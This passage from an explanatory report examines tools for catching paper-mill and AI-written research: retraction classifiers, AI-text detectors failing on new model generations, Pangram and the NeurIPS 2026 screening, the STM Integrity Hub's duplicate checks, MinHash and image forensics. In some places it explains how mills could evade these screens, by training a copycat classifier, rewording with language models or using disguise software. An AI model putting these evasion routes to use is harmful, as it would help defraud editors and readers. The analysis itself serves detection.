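A classifier can also use reputation directly. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict retractions of biomedical papers from the abstract plus ratings of the authors, their institutions and the journal. The ratings raised its average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, from 66.5 to 76.2. When they compared its predictions for papers with similar abstracts, they found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of 2,192 test papers. The method that removed most of the bias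 also cut the F1 score to 49.9. Some of the difference between journals may be real, since mills favour certain ones. But marking papers down for appearing in a minor journal doesn't help an editor there decide which submissions to examine.

### Objections and reception

The *BMJ*, which published the study, responded favourably in an editorial that called the work "timely and necessary" and said large-scale detection "might be feasible" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *BMJ*).

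Barnett's team later used the same classifier to study whether suspect papers inflate citation counts. It flagged 12.3% of 33,159 papers from 20 leading molecular oncology journals. The main public objection came from Adam Day, founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, who was quoted in a Chinese news report on the study, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026). Day pointed out that earlier research had found false positives with BERT, and said it was unclear whether they affected the new results. Barnett replied that some of the flagged papers may be genuine but that, with so many papers, this would not change the overall trends.

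Barnett's reply is only partly convincing. A large sample evens out random errors but not systematic ones. If the classifier wrongly flags many honest Chinese papers, the flagged share will rise simply because China publishes more cancer research than it did in 1999. But even if a third of recent papers were Chinese and the classifier wrongly flagged one in seven of them, that would account for fewer than five percentage points of the roughly 15-point rise. So Barnett is probably right about the direction of the trend. Comparisons between countries or fields are less reliable because the false positive rate may differ between groups.

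### Whether fraud has a writing style

The classifier's success could mean that dishonest scientists write differently from honest ones, or only that certain mills reuse their sentences. In 2016 David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock tested the first explanation by comparing nearly 250 papers retracted for data fraud with about as many genuine ones. They found that the fraudulent papers were harder to read and more abstract, used more jargon and more causal words such as "because", and contained fewer positive words. They proposed that fraudulent authors write obscurely to make their claims harder to examine.

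Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, repeated the comparison with 800 fraudulent papers from 2013 to 2025. Two language models classified the retraction notices to identify fabricated data, manipulated images and similar misconduct, and a third decided the cases where their answers differed. Each fraudulent paper had a control from the same journal and year, and in 98% of pairs the topic also matched. This matching removes most of the shortcuts available with Scancar and colleagues' controls, although Markowitz did not match authors by country.

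The fraudulent papers again scored higher on a combined index of obscure writing, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 58% of the time. Contrary to the original finding, the fraudulent papers were easier to read than the genuine ones. Markowitz suggests that mill papers might explain this, since they may be formulaic and simple while still lacking detail.

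He also doubts that fraudulent authors are mainly trying to confuse readers. Fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, which statistically accounted for 86% of the difference in obscurity. He thinks people who describe research that didn't happen as reported have fewer details to offer. If that is correct, this trace may remain even when a mill changes its template, because removing it would require inventing the details as well as the results.

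The differences are too small to be used for screening. The five measures of obscure writing classified 60.7% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used more than 100 word categories reached 71.6%, and one that used individual words and two-word phrases reached 75.6%. The last model had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 74%, so at a base rate of 10%, only about a quarter of the papers it flagged would be flagged correctly. Markowitz himself considers these methods unsuitable for detecting new cases.

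Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, had similar results with 9,028 papers, half retracted and half unretracted from the same journals and years. BERT classified 60.9% correctly, and their best model 68.2%. But some of the papers were retracted for honest errors, and there is no reason to expect a paper's wording to reveal those. They also retrained only the last layers of BERT. For both reasons, their figures can't show how well Scancar and colleagues' classifier would do against matched controls.

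The large gap between 91% and these lower figures probably has two causes. Mill templates are more distinctive than fraud in general, and elite and Nordic controls are easier to tell apart from mill papers than neighbours in the same journal would be. Measuring how much each contributes would require a classifier trained on mill papers alone, with controls matched by journal, year, topic and country. On the present evidence, fraud in general has at most a faint style, which changes with the people who commit it, while the strong signal comes from particular mills and their templates.

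### Confirmed cases and lasting templates

The classifier can recognise only the kinds of mill paper in its training set, so it needs a steady supply of confirmed cases. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports 246 paper-mill retractions in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023. Much of the increase came from mass retractions at a few publishers, so the examples overrepresent the mills those publishers caught. The labels are also uncertain, because Retraction Watch's staff assign the "Paper Mill" tag from the wording of the retraction notice. COPE's advice to keep the words "paper mill" out of these notices may be fair to authors, but it makes future cases harder to label.

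The method also depends on mills using their templates for longer than publishers take to retract the papers. Templates appear to change. Papers from 2014 and 2015 made up 25% of the mill papers that the classifier missed but only 8% of the validation papers. The mix of controls and mill papers can't fully explain that gap. Language models make it easy to change the wording for every customer. Scancar and colleagues mention new templates as one possible reason why the flagged share stopped rising after 2022. Other possibilities are better defences at journals and delays in adding recent papers to PubMed. A screen based on old templates can't distinguish a mill that has closed from one that has changed its wording.

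Three journals at a large publisher are now trying the classifier on new submissions. They don't reject a paper because of a flag alone. They also don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn from them. The team has kept the model and its code private too. But the retraction data are public and the article describes the method, so a mill with a capable programmer could build a similar classifier and reword its abstracts until they passed.

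## Detectors of AI-written text when new models arrive

The cancer classifier learned the templates of past mills and may miss papers that use new ones. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar weakness, because they learn patterns in the output of existing language models and companies keep releasing new models. Some journals and conferences still screen submissions with these detectors, and in 2026 one conference rejected 178 papers largely because of detector scores.

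### How a detector reaches a verdict

A language model builds a text from words it rates as likely, so its writing tends to be more predictable than a human's. The simplest detectors use a second language model to measure how predictable a text is. Trained detectors learn from examples of human and AI text, much as the cancer classifier learned from mill papers and controls. They give a new text a higher score the more it resembles the AI examples.

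The detector flags a text when its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores thousands of texts that people wrote before ChatGPT and picks the value that only 1% of them reach. The false positive rate is then 1%, at least for similar texts. The developer can't set the sensitivity this way, because it depends on how closely future AI text resembles the examples.

### What happens at a new generation

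Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how much sensitivity a detector loses when new models appear. They took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covers all fields. They used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model rewrote every abstract by reducing it to bullet points and expanding those into a new abstract. The researchers trained detectors on four fifths of the papers and tested them on the rest, with every threshold set to a false positive rate of 1%.

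Detectors trained on text from the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites across the 23 versions. Journals rarely have such a detector, because manuscripts written with a new model can arrive before anyone has collected examples of its text. So the researchers also trained detectors on only a company's earlier versions. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026 that anyone can download.

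| Trained on rewrites by | Tested on rewrites by | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 100.0% |
| OpenAI versions before GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 (three variants) | GPT-4 | at most 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 | 86% |

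The false positive rate stays at about 1% throughout, so an editor couldn't tell from the flags on human text that the detector had stopped working. If one abstract in ten were a Muse-Glimmer rewrite, 92% of the up-to-date detector's flags would be correct, compared with 30% of the outdated one's.

Detector failures don't track a model's age or the company that made it. A detector built for one company's model can work on a rival's model from the same period and fail on the first company's next generation. It can also fail on older models, which matters because papers written with GPT-4 are still in the literature.

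Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno counted the words in each version's rewrites and compared every pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the relative frequencies of a word $w$ in the two sets, and $M(w)$ is their average, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

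The divergence is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets have no words in common. Across the 253 pairs, detection was poorer when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85). The two versions that the detectors missed, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, also had the largest divergences from their nearest predecessors. A publisher could calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's text on the day the model comes out. But two failures are too few to establish how large a divergence should cause alarm.

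The result also held for a simpler detector that used only word frequencies. When trained on earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 1.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones. However, the result depends on how much the model rewrites. In a smaller test with 500 abstracts, the researchers asked the models only to improve clarity and coherence. Even detectors trained on the current version then caught a median of 75.9%, compared with 97.3% for full rewrites at the same scale.

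### Covering every model at once

An obvious remedy is to keep one detector for every version and flag an abstract if any of them reacts. That catches 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites and more for every other version, but the false positives add up. If the 23 detectors made independent errors at 1% each, the share of human abstracts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.99^{23} = 0.206$$

or 20.6%. Nakajima and Mizuno observed 11.9%, because the same human abstracts tend to set off several detectors. The 23 detectors produced about as many false flags as 13 independent ones would have. That is still one human abstract in eight.

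With thresholds raised until the whole set of detectors flagged only 1.1% of human abstracts, median sensitivity stayed at 99.3%, but the set missed 16% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A similar detector trained without any Muse-Glimmer text missed more than half of them. Retraining therefore helps, but a detector that covers many model generations can do worse on a new generation than a detector built only for that generation.

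### Pangram's errors

Most publishers would buy a detector instead of building one, so Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector that researchers have also applied to public comments. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 0.11%. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 rewrites to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer rewrites, even though the researchers counted the label "AI-assisted" as a correct detection. Newer model versions were not generally harder for Pangram to detect, and it did best on GPT-5, on which the researchers' own outdated detectors had failed. The company retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so these figures describe an old product.

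Other tests have found far fewer misses. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. The AI texts were entirely machine-written, which makes them easier to recognise than rewrites. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks using papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts a model wrote from the body of the article, but 64% of those it made by rewriting the original abstract. GPTZero caught 84% and 38%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals.

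GPTZero and Pangram also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. The two products disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. Part of the disagreement comes from the cutoffs each product uses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

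A Pangram flag on an abstract is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote or reworked it. If one abstract in ten were an AI rewrite, Pangram caught only 20% of those rewrites, and its false positive rate were at the top of the confidence interval, about 95% of its flags would still be correct. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the abstract unaided. Karr and colleagues found that software designed to disguise AI text defeats both products, and a paper mill has more reason to use such software than an honest author who used a chatbot to correct grammar.

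### The NeurIPS screening

*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the same version of Pangram on 969 submissions. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track's rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI.

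Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. In the first run, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%.

A long window can contain a few AI sentences among many human ones, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%:

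- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- Another 79 scored at least 80%, and their authors had other submissions that raised suspicion.
- The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, although their authors had denied using AI or had not declared any use.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% but had no other evidence against them. Their authors could avoid rejection by supplying a version history showing the content before and after AI editing.

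Given Pangram's low false positive rate, nearly all of the 178 papers probably contained AI text, but some may have had only the copy-editing that the rules allowed. To test whether Pangram flags such editing, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages from older papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but with only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Papers were rejected only if most of their text was flagged, which protects authors against scattered errors but doesn't help someone who had a chatbot polish every paragraph in the same way.

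Karr and colleagues think such an author is at serious risk, because Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that a model had only "refined". However, their prompt told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. That goes beyond correcting grammar, so their result doesn't contradict the chairs' test. Nobody knows how often an honest author would exceed the limit with the wide range of ordinary editing that neither test covers.

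The chairs acknowledged that they often can't distinguish authors who use AI extensively but responsibly from those who break the rules, and they decided that the responsible authors should carry the burden of proof. That decision is defensible for a rule about how people write a paper, because Pangram measures something close to that, but the same score would be poor grounds for an accusation of fraud.

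### Writers who use English as a second language

In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones, plausibly because people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and more standard phrasing, which makes their text predictable. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) also described this mechanism but concluded that there was not yet enough evidence of bias.

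Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, have since tested 13 publicly available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company before 2023. The false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The most extreme values arose partly because the researchers applied one fixed threshold to all the detectors instead of calibrating each on human text.

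Their comparison of each document before and after editing is more informative because the author and content stay the same. Corrections by a native-speaking editor raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Both detectors evidently react to how polished the English is, but in opposite directions. A wrongly flagged writer therefore can't count on better English to help.

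The study has no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show how large the bias is or whether Pangram has it. One author also works for the editing company. Binoculars had a false positive rate of 0.0%, but this is weak evidence that it is fair to non-native writers, because the detector flags almost nothing. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it caught a median of only 2.5% of the rewrites.

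Even a detector without this bias would affect non-native writers more, because they have more reason to use AI, for instance to translate a paper. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the product's scope. An editor who sees only the score can't tell that it came from a translation.

### Estimating the share in a collection

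It is often easier to estimate how much of a collection involves AI than to judge one paper in it. Suppose a word appears in a certain share of human texts and a different share of AI texts. In a collection where a fraction $a$ of the texts come from AI,

$$\text{observed} = (1 - a) \times \text{human} + a \times \text{AI}$$

The three frequencies are enough to solve for $a$ without classifying individual texts. A single word is almost no evidence about a single paper, but the random variation averages out over thousands of papers.

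Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this model to peer reviews at four AI conferences. They measured how often adjectives such as "commendable" occurred in older human reviews and in reviews they generated with a language model. The value of $a$ that best fitted the new reviews implied that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. The method's weak point is the AI frequency, which changes with the model and the prompt. Two studies that applied this approach to computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

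In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) extended each word's earlier frequency trend and treated any excess over it as a sign of AI use, so they didn't need to generate any AI text. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. This is a lower bound because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of the telltale words. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared several such studies and put the share for all 2024 papers at around 10%, perhaps slightly higher.

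Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that these figures were much too low. The word "these", for instance, appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points. But a third of the AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they add nothing to the excess. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, the model gives

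$$a = \frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.25$$

The true share can only be higher, because some AI-edited abstracts lack the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for sets of words large enough that nearly every AI-edited paper would contain at least one. For full papers, this raised the estimate to 52% for 2024 and 89% for December 2025. These figures are the share of papers with any AI editing, whereas Liang and colleagues estimated the share of text that was AI-edited.

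The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have continued along its old trend. With one fixed set of words, 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one, compared with 83% in 2022. This gives an estimate of 68%, which implies that about 84% of papers would have contained one of the words without AI help. If people had picked up the words from chatbots and that figure was 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. The exact share is uncertain, but a majority is plausible. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

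Researchers can also use detectors to estimate how common AI text is in a collection if they correct for the detectors' errors, as in the calculation for cancer papers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5.1 million web pages, allowing error rates to differ by language, type of site and text length. It estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. This method still depends on labelled examples to show how much the detector misses.

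### When honest authors use AI too

As more honest authors use AI, a flag for AI text becomes weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers come from mills, that every mill uses AI, and that a perfect detector flags every paper that contains AI text and no others. If 10% of the honest papers also contain AI text, the detector flags 190 papers, and 53% of them come from mills. If half of the honest papers do, the proportion falls to 18%. At 89%, it is 11%, barely above the 10% expected from picking papers at random. Improving the detector can't raise these proportions, because it already makes no errors.

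Those flags would also fall unevenly across countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority involved AI, compared with 37% from countries with one. Even if the detector produced no false positives, an editor who treated AI use as suspicious would suspect papers from the first group about twice as often.

A detector's flag can help show deception when it contradicts something the author has said, as it did for the NeurIPS authors who denied using AI. Coordination is harder to show with these tools, because a thousand people who each get help from the same chatbot will produce texts with the same overused words as one person who uses it to write all thousand.

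## Duplicate checks shared between publishers: the STM Integrity Hub

Coordination is easier to show when the same manuscript turns up in two places at once. Most publishers forbid authors to submit a paper to several journals at the same time, partly because each journal has to find its own reviewers, which has become harder. *The unseen work that helps peer reviewers make a difference* (Eggleton, 2026) reports that editors now send 4.5 invitations for every completed review, up from 2.3 in 2018. A paper mill has a customer waiting and little reason to obey the rule, since sending one manuscript to five journals gives it five chances of acceptance.

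A single publisher can't detect this because manuscripts under review are confidential. Software that compares a new submission with published papers can't find the copies under review elsewhere, so each of the five publishers sees one ordinary submission. Cafolla (2024) explains in *A community-driven boost for research integrity* that mills targeted several publishing houses at once because they knew the publishers didn't share information. In 2022, the publishers' association STM launched a prototype of its Integrity Hub to compare submissions across competing companies.

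### Comparing manuscripts in confidence

The Hub's duplicate check started as a pilot in October 2023. UKSG's *STM Integrity Hub launches new research integrity tool* (2023) names Sage, Taylor & Francis and IOP Publishing among the first publishers to join.

*Duplicate submissions*, a set of staff instructions from Rockefeller University Press (RUP), describes how the check works. When an author submits a manuscript, the journal's submission system automatically sends the manuscript's data to the Hub. The Hub looks for a match among the manuscripts that member journals are still considering. If it finds one, it alerts both publishers and shows how closely the abstracts and author lists agree. RUP then puts the paper on hold and investigates. If RUP staff confirm the duplicate, the other publisher can see the confirmation. Staff can also mark the manuscript as a suspected mill product, but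 only RUP and STM can see that label.

The STM Integrity Hub screens manuscripts without letting editors browse a competitor's submissions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The New STM Integrity Hub* (2022), an interview with two of the project's leaders, explains that the screening tools scan manuscripts, or parts of them, inside a shared environment and return the results only to the publishers concerned.

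The Hub removes a manuscript from the comparison once a journal accepts or rejects it or the author withdraws it. This protects honest authors, who routinely send a rejected paper to another journal. It also lets a mill try one journal after another without setting off the check, although that takes longer than submitting to several at once.

Honest authors can still trigger an alert. A reader's comment below *The Research Integrity Hub* (Van Rossum, 2024) explains one way this could happen. An editor invites an author to revise a paper after harsh reviews, but the author gives up on the journal and submits elsewhere. The first journal may still list the paper as under consideration. In a survey that Cafolla cites, publishers thought that about half of all duplicates came from mills. A duplicate is therefore good evidence that an author broke the journal's rule, but by the publishers' estimate,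 its positive predictive value (PPV) for mill involvement is only about 50%.

In 2024 the check found duplicates among slightly more than 1% of submissions, and van Rossum expected the rate to rise as more publishers joined. If the Hub receives a fraction $p$ of all submissions, and a mill sends a manuscript to two journals chosen at random, the chance that the Hub receives both copies is $p^2$. This chance is 1% when the Hub covers a tenth of submissions and 4% when it covers a fifth, so doubling the coverage quadruples the number of pairs it can detect. Authors actually choose journals in their own field, so both copies are more likely to reach members than this estimate suggests. But a mill that knows which publishers are members can avoid detection by sending them only one copy.

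At first the check compared only titles, abstracts and similar data, so a mill could escape it by rewriting those. In 2024 Elsevier gave the Hub a tool that compares full texts, at no charge.

### Many tools and a human decision

Besides duplicate submissions, the Hub checks for signals such as references to retracted papers and email addresses from a list of fake domains that publishers' integrity staff compile together. Publishers choose which tools to use. Some checks run automatically on every submission, and staff can request a closer check of a particular manuscript.

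One of these tools, Papermill Alarm from Clear Skies, gives each manuscript a traffic-light rating. According to STM, red means high similarity to known mill products, orange means moderate similarity, and green means none. The version added to the Hub in 2023 worked best on cancer research. Chemistry World reports that Papermill Alarm combines its individual checks into one score through network analysis, a technique banks use to find fraud by looking at how suspicious details are connected. Like the cancer classifier, the tool may miss papers from a new mill and rate them green.

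The publisher's staff look at the Hub's signals and decide for themselves whether to reject a manuscript, investigate it or send it to reviewers. STM says combining signals makes detection more accurate, but it gives no error rates. If staff investigate every flag, the false alarms add up, as they did with the 23 detectors of AI-written text.

### How near-duplicate detection works

Publishers keep the details of their tools secret from mills, but the standard way to find near-duplicate texts is public. A program cuts each text into overlapping word sequences, for example words one to three, then two to four, and so on. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together:

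$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts without a common sequence score 0. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested sequence lengths from 3 to 15 and got the best results with 3.

Suppose a manuscript contains the sentence "The treated cells grew more slowly than the control cells after two days of exposure". The sentence has 15 words, so it contains 13 three-word sequences. The table compares it with a lightly edited version and a full paraphrase.

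| Second sentence | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treated cells grew more slowly than the untreated cells after two days of exposure | 10 | 16 | 0.63 |
| Exposure for 48 hours slowed the growth of treated cells compared with controls | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Changing "control" to "untreated" stops the three sequences that contain the word from matching. The paraphrase reports the same finding but shares no sequence with the original, so it scores no higher than an unrelated sentence.

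Changing one word in a whole manuscript has almost no effect on the similarity score, but replacing every tenth word lowers it to about 0.54, and replacing every third word lowers it to 0. A text spinner can make that many replacements, and a language model can make them without leaving tortured phrases behind.

Comparing every pair of texts directly would take too long, since 200,000 manuscripts form about 20 billion pairs. The usual solution is MinHash, which according to *RETSim* (2023) has been part of the most common method for more than two decades. It uses a hash function, which turns each word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. For each text, the program keeps only the smallest number. Two texts have the same smallest number if the sequence that produced it occurs in both. Because every distinct sequence is equally likely to produce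 the smallest number, the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity:

$$P\big(\min h(A) = \min h(B)\big) = J(A,B)$$

The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions and counts the matches. For the lightly edited sentence, it would find 63, give or take five. It can then group texts that share some of these hash values and compare only texts within the same group, a step called locality-sensitive hashing.

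Checking for matching text is still useful because many people copy without disguising it. *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) describes a machine-learning tool that IOP Publishing ran on about half a million reviewers' reports. In nearly 2,500 cases, more than 60% of a report closely matched other reports, some of them under different reviewers' names. IOP now discards such reports and appoints new reviewers. It held all the reports itself, so it didn't need other publishers' data to find the copies.

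### Comparing meaning

Comparing embeddings catches some of the paraphrases that word matching misses. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network calculates from a text. The network is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A program can treat two lists as arrows and measure the angle between them, which is small when the meanings are close. The sentence about treated cells and its paraphrase would normally have very similar embeddings.

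*RETSim* notes that general-purpose embeddings had not consistently beaten MinHash at finding near-duplicates. Its own model learned specifically to recognise texts after typing errors, word changes and edits to sentences or paragraphs, which is a narrower task than recognising any text with the same meaning.

The larger difficulty is that people can express the same idea without copying it. A second laboratory that ran the same experiment and saw the same slow growth might independently have written the paraphrase in the table, word for word. An embedding can show that the two sentences have similar meanings, but not whether one author had seen the other's text. It would also group laboratories that replicate each other's work, or citizens who oppose a regulation for the same reason. A stricter threshold would separate more of these people but miss more of the thorough paraphrases.

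If two research papers have similar meaning and identical tables, this suggests a common source. Two laboratories that independently reach the same conclusion will rarely obtain the same values to two decimal places, unless they analysed the same public dataset. A mill can remove this clue by having a language model change the numbers too, and a comment that only expresses an opinion has no numbers to compare.

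### Reused images and new ones

A reused image is stronger evidence than a reused sentence, because two photographs of different cells won't match in every detail by chance. *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that two commercial tools, ImageTwin and Proofig, compare a paper's images with millions of published ones and also look for repeated parts. Matches can also connect papers into networks. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for spotting duplicated images by eye, finds the tools very helpful for checking large numbers of papers but still looks at papers herself. She gives no error rates, so it's unclear how often a match indicates misconduct.

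These comparisons require an earlier copy of the image, so they have nothing to match when a mill generates a new image for every paper. Van Rossum warned in 2024 that the available tools could not detect most fabricated data, because they looked for duplicated or altered material.

Detectors can search for signs of AI generation instead, but Bik doesn't consider them reliable. They often miss AI-generated images, and they can wrongly flag low-contrast pictures from older papers. Compression before publication also removes much of the fine detail that could reveal an image's origin. STM's *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research* describes AI-generated images as very hard or even impossible to detect with current technology. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist interviewed in the same Times Higher Education article as Bik, says researchers may use AI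 to remove noise from a real photograph, so an image can't always be classified as simply AI-generated or not.

Another approach is to verify genuine images. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tackling Science's Nasty Photoshop Problem* (2025) proposes signing them digitally, much as secure websites are signed. If a microscope signed each picture as it recorded it, any later change would invalidate the signature. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Times Higher Education that publishers are already working with makers of the machines that produce Western blots, a common test for proteins. A signature would prove that an instrument had recorded the image, but not that the caption described the sample correctly. A mill with a laboratory could still photograph the wrong cells, though this would cost more than generating an image with AI.

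### A constant 1,000 interceptions

STM (2025) and STM (2026) give figures for the Hub nine months apart.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Publishers using the Hub | more than 35 | more than 50 |
| Tools | 15 | 20 |
| Submissions intercepted each month as suspected mill papers | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share intercepted | 0.8% | 0.5% |

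Screening grew by 60%, but the number of interceptions stayed the same. That is surprising, because a larger Hub should detect a higher proportion of duplicates.

New members may receive fewer mill papers, but this explains the figures only if they receive hardly any. If the original 125,000 papers still led to 1,000 interceptions and the additional 75,000 led to interceptions at half that rate, the total would be 1,300. Mills may also have adapted by rewording each copy or avoiding member journals. In that case, the original members would be catching fewer papers than before.

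If STM rounds to the nearest thousand, interceptions could have risen from 600 to 1,400, or fallen by the same amount, without changing the published figure. The figure may also be out of date, because the June 2026 document still gives its source as data that publishers supplied in September 2025. STM must have updated the other figures but may have left this one unchanged.

The duplicate rate provides a rough check. If 1% of submissions were still duplicates and half of those came from mills, duplicates alone would account for 1,000 suspected mill papers among 200,000 submissions, leaving none for the other tools to have found. Perhaps some publishers don't use the duplicate check or don't act on every match, or the 1,000 is an old number. We can't tell from the published totals which explanation is right. Separate figures for publishers that belonged to the Hub on both dates would at least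 remove the effect of new members.

The totals also can't show how accurate the Hub is, because an interception means only that a publisher suspected a mill. Adam Day of Clear Skies told Chemistry World that around one paper in 50 shows signs of coming from a mill. If that held for the Hub's submissions, 4,000 of the 200,000 would be suspect and publishers would be stopping at most a quarter of them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the publisher Wiley's own tool flags up to one submission in seven, but that rate isn't comparable with the Hub's because it counts flags rather than interceptions.

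### Who has to take part

The Hub works because journals receive manuscripts through a limited number of editorial systems. It connects to seven of them, so it can compare manuscripts before they reach reviewers. A regulator already has such a checkpoint because every comment on a proposed rule goes to the same agency. A social media company, however, normally sees only the posts on its own service.

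Sharing also needs a legal basis, because the members are competitors and the manuscripts are confidential. STM's *Integrity Hub* explains that every participating publisher signs an agreement on using the service, which has to comply with privacy and competition law. Each publisher decides for itself what to do about a flagged paper. It would be much riskier legally for competitors to decide jointly which authors to reject than only to share a warning.

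Participation is voluntary, and members pay fees based on how many manuscripts they receive. The Hub screens 200,000 papers a month, or about 2.4 million a year. STM counts 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025. Journals reject many manuscripts, so total submissions must be higher than that, and the Hub must screen less than 38% of them. According to the STM report on publishers' practices, such joint projects still reach a limited proportion of the world's thousands of publishers, so mills can still submit to many journals outside them.

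The members also have to trust whoever runs the tools. Elsevier bought Clear Skies in November 2026 (*Elsevier enhances research integrity capabilities with Clear Skies acquisition*). Elsevier says Clear Skies will continue to serve its existing customers, but other publishers that use Papermill Alarm now rely on a competitor to tell them which submissions look suspicious.

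## Surges of formulaic papers from open health datasets

Duplicate checks can miss papers mass-produced from open health datasets, because these papers may contain no copying. The data are real and the wording is new, so a single paper may contain nothing suspicious, and the pattern appears only when someone counts the papers.

### One predictor and one disease

The best-documented case involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines around 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Its latest round has more than 700 variables, and free software can load them straight into an analysis program.

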